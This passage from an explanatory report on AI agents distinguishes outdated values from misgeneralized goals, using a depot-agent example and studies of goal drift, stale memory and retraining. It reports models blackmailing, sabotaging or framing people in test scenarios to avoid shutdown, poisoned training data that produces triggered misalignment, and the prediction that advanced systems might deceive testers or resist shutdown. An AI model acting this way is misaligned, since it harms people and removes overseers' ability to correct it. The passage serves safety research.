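Schulz and Scheuber examined a similar problem in an experiment on GPT-4. The model scored high on an anxiety questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and lower after then reading a relaxation text. They asked models from three other developers to predict how a person would score after reading the same texts, and all three predicted the direction and size of both changes. GPT-4 may therefore have continued a familiar kind of text, although correct predictions don't prove that this is all it did.

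A model can also describe the new situation accurately and still act on the old one. Varshney and Yadav trained a model to keep track of the rules in a conversation, and it listed both the current and the withdrawn rules correctly on 92% of turns. Yet it followed 26% of the withdrawn rules, compared with 11% for the same model before this training. Zhu reports a coding assistant that sometimes kept writing a function the user no longer wanted, next to a comment that it had removed the function.

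Sometimes an answer depends on an outdated fact without stating it, as when a plan for a weekend in Seattle assumes that the user lives there. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, found that automated checkers caught between 44% and 100% of outdated assumptions when the question or answer expressed them, but only 6% to 38% in open-ended requests. They define dependence by what would happen if the fact were different, which suggests a better test. The investigator can give two copies of the agent the same request and the same memory except for the user's city, then compare the plans.

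Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, asked trading agents at the end of each run which goal they were pursuing. The agents that had departed furthest from their assigned goal also named a wrong goal most often. If an agent names its old goal, that is therefore some evidence that it still pursues it, though naming the new goal is weak evidence that it has changed.

### Outdated memories

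The hypothetical scheduler that knew about the pandemic but kept proposing restaurants has a close parallel in experiments on memory. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, wrote 400 scenarios in which something a user says makes an earlier statement outdated without contradicting it directly. In one, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. Researchers placed both statements in a long history of other conversations and asked three kinds of question, each in a separate run:

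- whether the user still cycles to work
- for a bicycle maintenance plan, on the assumption that the user rides every day
- for a commuting plan, without mentioning either cycling or the injury.

Results differed greatly between the three kinds of prompt. When the old and new statements concerned the same fact, such as the user's city, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognized the change in 92% of direct questions and used the new fact in 71% of open-ended requests, but rejected only 30% of questions that assumed the old fact. Qwen3.5-27B scored 76%, 39% and 4%, respectively. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best overall score of the models tested, 55.2%. In later work with Claude Sonnet 5, Sun and He added a step that checked draft answers against changes in the user's situation, and reached 73.6%.

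These failures fit an outdated belief held in text. Each old statement was right when the user made it, until a later statement replaced it. The experiment does not show that the outdated belief was in the weights, because the researchers supplied it in the conversation history or a memory system. A new conversation without that text would remove it.

The tendency to rely on the old statement may still come from training. If a model usually earned approval by accepting users' assumptions, it could have learned to accept them even when the conversation contradicts them. That would resemble goal misgeneralization, but this is conjecture, because Chao and colleagues did not examine how the models' training had scored such answers.

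Memory software can also introduce errors. In *StaleBench*, Murshed (2026) stored successive versions of real facts, such as the teams an athlete had played for, and asked for the current version. An ordinary search by similarity ranked an outdated version first for 53% of questions. An agent with the right goal and sound reasoning may therefore still act on outdated information.

Sorting the closest matches by date put the current version first for 92.5% of questions. But the old version usually remained among the results, and one of the two models given these results answered less accurately than it did with the unsorted ones. Adding a corrected note to the dispatcher's files therefore does not test what happens without the old note.

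### Withdrawn instructions

The lapses that Varshney and Yadav measured also began as correct behaviour. The model used a format that the user had asked for, then sometimes kept using it after the user withdrew the request. The old request was still in the conversation, so it is a plausible source of the lapses. But further training more than doubled them, so the weights also affected how strongly the old request influenced the model.

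One form of that training used only single requests, in which nobody withdrew a rule. An agent would have earned the same approval throughout whether it followed the rules in force or any rule the user had mentioned. Lapses rose slightly, from 11% to 15%, which fits goal misgeneralization, although the margins of error overlap.

That explanation is incomplete. Lapses also rose when the model was trained to imitate only correct answers in conversations with withdrawn rules. They fell to 4% after Varshney and Yadav added pairs of answers in which the worse one followed a withdrawn rule. Pairs that concerned only current rules increased lapses. Training had to discourage the old behaviour as well as give good examples of the new one, as with the unrewarded blue diamonds in the maze model.

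A model can follow a withdrawn requirement even if it never acted on that requirement earlier in the conversation. In Zhu's experiment, the model read a series of user messages that imposed several requirements and withdrew one, before writing its only answer. An 8-billion-parameter model still followed the withdrawn requirement in 1.1% of cases with two requirements and 40.3% of cases with eight. Stronger models did not do this, so the failure may reflect limited ability to keep track of instructions.

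### Goal drift

Goal drift is a gradual departure from the goal an agent was given. Arike and colleagues studied it in a simulated investment fund. In the system prompt, they told agents to pursue profit first, as a means to their main goal of reducing emissions, and to switch to the main goal after reaching a target. The longer the first phase lasted, the more the agents behaved afterward as if profit were still the goal.

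To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with meaningless text of the same length. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they instead replaced only the agent's earlier replies with repeated nonsense, agents were more likely to fail the longer the first phase was. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy patterns from their own past behaviour.

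In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in the same simulated fund. When the models started afresh with the goal of maximizing profit, they barely drifted from it over 30 steps, even under pressure to reduce emissions. Some of the same models then took over from an older model, GPT-4o mini, that had drifted over 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

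The weights were the same in both conditions, so the inherited history caused the change in behaviour. The models cannot have been acting on a value they had learned correctly and failed to update, because the history came from another model that was already behaving wrongly. The result also does not establish goal misgeneralization, since nobody compared the behaviour with the models' training rewards.

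Another test by Menon and colleagues comes closer to an outdated goal, because the agent's original behaviour was right until its instructions changed. The agent pursued profit for 15 steps, and the researchers then changed the goal in the system prompt to lowering emissions. The standard versions of Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal, while the GPT and Gemini models switched at once.

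The switching test by Arike and colleagues differs because its instruction never changed. The agent had to stop pursuing profit after reaching the target from the start, so an agent that continued was breaking the original rule as well as the current one. In both tests, agents received their goals in a prompt, and Arike and colleagues caution that agents may behave differently when they learn goals in training.

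## Choosing a remedy and checking that it worked

The table matches remedies to diagnoses, including two faults that can look similar from outside. The matches follow from the definitions, and experiments have tested only some of them.

| Diagnosis | Remedy | For the depot agent |
|---|---|---|
| A planning agent that lacks information | The missing news | Tell it that parcels no longer pay |
| Stale value | Current feedback on the outdated thing | Let it visit A under today's payments with learning switched on, and remove old trips to A from its replay buffer or old notes from its memory |
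| Misgeneralized goal | Discriminating situations, or a training method that seeks them out | Train it at sites where the parcel lies somewhere other than A |
| An outdated goal that later training never ruled out | The old object, present and unrewarded | Train it on letters at sites that also have parcels, and pay only for letters |
| Wrong reward | A corrected reward, then retraining | Pay for fetching the parcel, not for reaching A |

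### Refreshing a stale value

With a step size of 0.2, five unrewarded visits to A are enough to make version S prefer B. The remedy is therefore mostly to remove whatever kept those visits from having an effect, such as frozen weights or a buffer full of old trips.

The agent should also keep making occasional visits to A after it has switched to B. Suppose payments for parcels resume once Q(A) has fallen to 3.28. An agent that now always drives to B never observes the change, so its low estimate becomes outdated too. A single exploratory trip to A would raise the estimate to 4.62, enough for the agent to choose A again.

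To replace old records selectively, the method in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* needs a measure of how similar two records are. A network learns this measure from random exploration at the start of training by placing two situations close together if a single action leads from one to the other. According to the paper, random exploration may not reach enough of a complicated environment for this to work. Operators should also be sure of the diagnosis before they delete anything. In version M, the records of old trips to A are still correct for the original sites, and deleting them would remove the evidence that a parcel there earns 10.

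If a language-model dispatcher's only fault is an outdated note, correcting the note fixes it without retraining. Deleting the old line is probably safer than marking it as withdrawn, because the model Varshney and Yadav tested broke more rules when its instructions also listed withdrawn ones.

### Giving the depot agent the wrong remedy

If the operators mistake version M for version S and give it another 1,000 trips at the original sites, every trip to A yields the 10 that the agent expects. It then returns to the new sites with the same estimate and drives to the empty depot, perhaps faster than before because of the extra practice.

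The opposite mistake, treating an outdated value as goal misgeneralization, does more damage. Version S has made three trips to A without reward, so Q(A) has fallen to 5.12, and two more would make it switch to B. The operators decide that its goal has misgeneralized, so they retrain it on more varied examples in their old simulator, which places parcels at A, C and D but still gives a reward of 10 for each. Three trips to A raise the estimate to 6.10, 6.88 and 7.50, and the agent learns to value parcels at C and D as well. Back at work, it passes up the reward of 4 at B to fetch parcels from all over the site, none of which brings any reward. Before the retraining, it did this only when the parcel was at A.

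### How many discriminating situations are enough

The right kind of data can still fail if the agent has no way to tell the situations apart. Suppose version M's estimate for A takes no account of whether a parcel is there. Developers add training sites where A is empty, so that a share p of its trips to A pay 0 and the rest pay 10. The estimate then settles, on average, at

10 × (1 − p)

The expected value of A stays above 4, the value of B, until p, the share of empty sites, exceeds 0.6. With half the sites empty, the agent still expects 5 from A and drives there every time. With 70% empty, it expects 3 and drives to B every time, even at sites where a parcel worth 10 is waiting at A. No share of empty sites makes it behave correctly at both kinds of site, because it uses the same expected value for A at all of them.

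An agent that can see the parcel can keep separate estimates for A with a parcel and A without one. Even if the estimate for the empty depot starts at 10, five visits bring it down to 3.28. If only 2% of training sites have an empty A, the agent meets five of them in about 250 trips. A neural network usually needs more than five examples, because whatever it learns about the empty depot also affects its estimate for the full one. How many it needs depends on how well it separates the two cases, but sites with an empty A never have to be the majority.

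Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents in CoinRun, varying how often they placed the coin randomly instead of at the end of the level. Random placement in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced how often the agents ran past the coin in test levels, and more random placement reduced it further. An agent that ignored the coin in those 2% of levels would have lost at most 2% of its reward, so even this small loss was enough to change what the agents learned.

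The share that agents needed ranged from about 1% to about 10% in the mazes built by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, so 2% is not a general rule. An agent that has already learned to run to the wall may need more.

### Training that seeks out discriminating situations

If discriminating situations are rare, a training method can look for them and use them more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one way of doing this, based on regret, which is how much reward an agent loses compared with the best possible policy in the same situation:

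regret = best possible reward − reward the agent gets

The agent that always drives to A has an average regret of only 0.1, because only one training site in a hundred has the parcel at C. Ordinary training may therefore stop before the agent learns to go to C. Minimax regret training instead minimizes the worst-case regret, which is 10 at the unusual site. An adversary, a second program, picks the sites where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. The adversary would keep picking sites with the parcel at C until the agent learned to go there.

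Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close enough to the minimax optimum can't misgeneralize badly within the range of situations that the adversary can choose from. The argument is short when the agent can see which situation it is in:

1. Such an agent could in principle act optimally everywhere, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0.
2. A policy within ε of this optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε, even against the worst mix of situations.
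3. The mix it meets after training can't be worse than the worst mix, so it loses at most ε there too.

For an agent that can't see everything, the guarantee also has to allow for losses that no policy could avoid with the information available. Suppose the depot agent can't see whether the parcel is at A or missing altogether. Driving to A when it is empty loses 4, and driving to B when the parcel is at A loses 6. The best compromise is to choose A at random on 60% of trips, which loses an average of 2.4 whether or not the parcel is there. Reducing this loss requires better information, such as a camera that shows the parcel, rather than a better adversary.

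Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary training with two existing methods that approximate minimax regret. One stores the mazes where the agent's estimated regret was highest and trains on them repeatedly. The other, ACCEL, also creates new mazes by making small random changes to stored ones. The share of discriminating mazes in the supply ranged from 0.001% to 10%. In a game where cheese usually lay in the corner of the maze, ordinary training needed a share of about 10% to work, while all the regret-based methods still worked at 1%. When ACCEL had access to the exact regret, it worked in all three games at every share above zero.

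Calculating exact regret requires knowing the best possible reward in each maze, which the researchers could work out only because their mazes were simple. The practical version uses the highest reward the agent has achieved in a maze. This can hide the situations the adversary is meant to find. If the depot agent has always driven to A at a site where the parcel is at C, its best and latest rewards there are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0 and the adversary discards the site. Something similar probably happened in Keys and Chests, where the agent rarely got a high reward by chance in mazes with few chests. ACCEL with estimated regret did worse there than ordinary training.

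The adversary also needs discriminating mazes to choose from. When the supply had none, the methods failed unless ACCEL's random changes could create some. Regret is calculated from the reward code, so it is out of date if the code is. In a simulator that still rewards fetching parcels, version S has no regret when it fetches one from A, so regret doesn't lead the adversary to pick those sites.

### Asking a supervisor for help

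Developers may have no discriminating situations to train on because they don't know what the agent will meet. In that case, the agent could ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tried this in CoinRun. They trained one agent with the coin at the end of the level and a supervisor agent with the coin in random places. At any step in the test levels, the first agent could let the supervisor choose the action.

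The researchers compared several rules for when to ask. Some measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action, and others used an anomaly detector that flagged images or internal activity unlike those in training. Every rule helped the agent reach the coin more often. But with the uncertainty rules, the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. Asking at random moments worked better than the uncertainty rules and about as well as the anomaly detector.

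To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues trained two rules directly in the test levels, which developers normally couldn't do. The first rule used the game image and triggered requests for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second used only the first agent's internal features and triggered requests less often with the coin (6.1%) than without it (13.4%). It had learned to trigger them near ledges, where coins often lay. Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent's features didn't represent the coin at all.

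If so, an agent with a working camera can still fail to detect the parcel, because nothing deeper in its network encodes what the camera shows. Training would then have to change the network's features before the agent could learn separate values for a full and an empty depot. By examining the features before retraining, developers could learn that a few unusual sites won't be enough.

Later work has found no reliable rule for when to ask for help. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods in 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments, and asking at random again did surprisingly well. In 10 environments, a rule trained under test conditions did substantially better, which suggests that the existing rules are too simple. Theoretical results are more encouraging. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking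 for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent's average loss and rate of asking can both fall towards zero, even where some mistakes are permanent. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) analyses agents that have no supervisor but can choose not to act when an input looks unfamiliar.

None of the rules based on unfamiliar inputs would help version S, because the parcel is at A and the site looks exactly as it did in training. Only the payment has changed, so the agent would need a rule triggered by its earnings, such as asking when it has earned zero three times in a row.

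Asking for help also leaves the fault in place. In the CoinRun experiment, the supervisor replaced some of the agent's actions, but nobody retrained the agent. Operators could save the situations in which the supervisor disagreed with the agent and use them as the discriminating situations that training lacked.

### Removing an old goal

As with the blue diamond, practice with letters alone won't remove an old preference for parcels, so the letter sites must also have unrewarded parcels. There is some evidence that Brown and Young's formula holds up when training includes such distractors. They fitted their model only to agents trained without distractors, then used it to predict the choices of agents trained with them. The average gap was 0.1535, almost the same as the 0.1513 they got by fitting the model to all the agents. But they trained these agents to test the model, not to repair old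 preferences.

If the depot agent has an outdated value for parcels and has also confused the parcel with its location, operators should update the payments in the simulator before varying the sites. Otherwise, training on varied sites will teach the agent to look everywhere for parcels that no longer earn a payment.

### Why the difference matters for safety

An agent that is still learning corrects an outdated value through the mistakes that value causes. A misgeneralized goal earns full reward in familiar situations, so no amount of feedback from those situations can weaken it. The agent may work well for years before it meets a situation in which its goal and the intended one call for different actions. Even then, feedback may not correct the goal. In the Cultural Transmission experiment by Shah and colleagues, the agent could observe its losses and still followed the misleading partner.

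Greater ability makes this worse. Langosco and colleagues point out that an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, but one that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to cause arbitrarily bad outcomes. For the same reason, Abdel Sadek and colleagues warn that training methods could do harm if they made an agent's skills more reliable in new situations without doing the same for its goal. A planning agent with outdated information about parcels corrects itself when it gets new information, while one that pursues A for its own sake uses a better map to reach the empty depot sooner.

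Langosco and colleagues extend the argument to highly advanced systems, which might deceive their operators or resist being shut down to serve their goal. If such a system understood that operators were testing whether it followed the parcel, it could also interfere with the repair by following the parcel during the test and driving to A afterwards. This part of the argument is a prediction, and the CoinRun agents did nothing like this.

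The contrast is weaker in some cases. A frozen agent never corrects a stale value, and one mistake may cause serious harm. If the parcels at A contained a medicine that doctors have since found to be dangerous, the first delivery would matter more than how quickly the agent learned from it. Version M does get corrective feedback if it keeps learning at the new sites. The danger comes from getting feedback only where the wrong pursuit is still rewarded. Misgeneralization creates that condition by definition, while a stale value meets it only if the agent no longer experiences the changed reward.

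Abdel Sadek and colleagues also see a reason for optimism as systems become more capable. A more capable system should be a better adversary, and so better at finding the rare situations in which another agent's goal fails.

### If the model needs retraining anyway

Many deployed models are frozen, so developers have to retrain them whichever fault they have. Developers still need to identify the fault, because each one requires different training data. Version S needs familiar sites with new payments, while version M needs new sites with the familiar payments. Training either version on the other's data would leave its fault in place.

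A sceptic could argue that developers should always combine the two repairs by training on varied sites under today's payments. This would work for the depot agent, since version S would learn that parcels pay nothing anywhere and version M would learn to follow the payments. If sites are easy to simulate and there are only a few things to vary, the combined repair may well take less work than the diagnosis.

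Retraining becomes harder when the developers don't know what to vary. The parcel's position mattered for version M, but it could have been the parcel's colour, the number of depots or the time of day, and each added factor multiplies the number of training sites needed. A diagnosis narrows the search and shows where else to look for problems. If one value is outdated, others that the agent learned in the same period may be too, and if the agent learned one proxy, the same training sites may have taught it others. If the problem is an outdated note in a memory file, the developers don't need to retrain the agent.

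### Checking the repair

A repair can work on the test that revealed the fault but fail elsewhere. The clearest example is in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's attempt to correct a fault in its model Claude Sonnet 4. In fictional scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged a competitor's research or framed someone for a crime to achieve its goal or avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained it on similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well.

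| Training data | Size (tokens, roughly words or parts of words) | Misaligned behaviour in the test scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour | About 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour with better reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

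The last two datasets worked equally well on these scenarios. But training on similar scenarios did not reduce misaligned behaviour in a separate automated audit of a wider range of situations. The model trained on advice did better in the audit, even though in its training data the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only had to help. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

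They consider such training sensible for a narrow problem, such as one known trick for getting round a model's safeguards. But here they thought the scenarios had revealed a broader gap. Claude's earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools, so in the new scenarios it probably fell back on what it had learned from stories about AI. This resembles an old goal that later training never ruled out, although they didn't test for a stale value or a misgeneralized goal. Adding tools to the training conversations improved the test results faster, even though no conversation required the tools, which is consistent with their explanation.

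The check should also include prompts that resemble the original training data. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, while the rest were harmless. The model never gave a misaligned answer when someone bored on a road trip asked for suggestions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip instead. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of standard questions, but this rose to 25% when the prompt asked for the answer as Python code.

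For the depot agent, suppose the repair of version M used sites with the parcel at C. The operators freeze both repaired agents and test them with the parcel in several places, including one that the repair never used. A successful repair would give these results:

| Test site | Repaired version S | Repaired version M |
|---|---|---|
| Original site, parcel at A | Goes to B | Goes to A |
| Parcel at C, as in the repair | Goes to B | Goes to C |
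| Parcel at D, which the repair never used | Goes to B | Goes to D |
| No parcel anywhere | Goes to B | Goes to B |
| Parcel at D, with A made to look exactly as it did in training | Goes to B | Goes to D |

If the fault has become rare, a short run of tests can miss it. An agent that still goes wrong on 1% of trips has about a 37% chance of passing 100 tests without an error. It takes about 300 error-free tests to rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, and the result applies only to the kinds of site that the operators tested.

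The developers must keep some of the test sites out of training. If the agent fails at sites where the parcel is at depot D, and they add those sites to its training data, a later pass at D no longer shows whether the agent follows the parcel to new places. They then need to test it with the parcel at a new depot, E.
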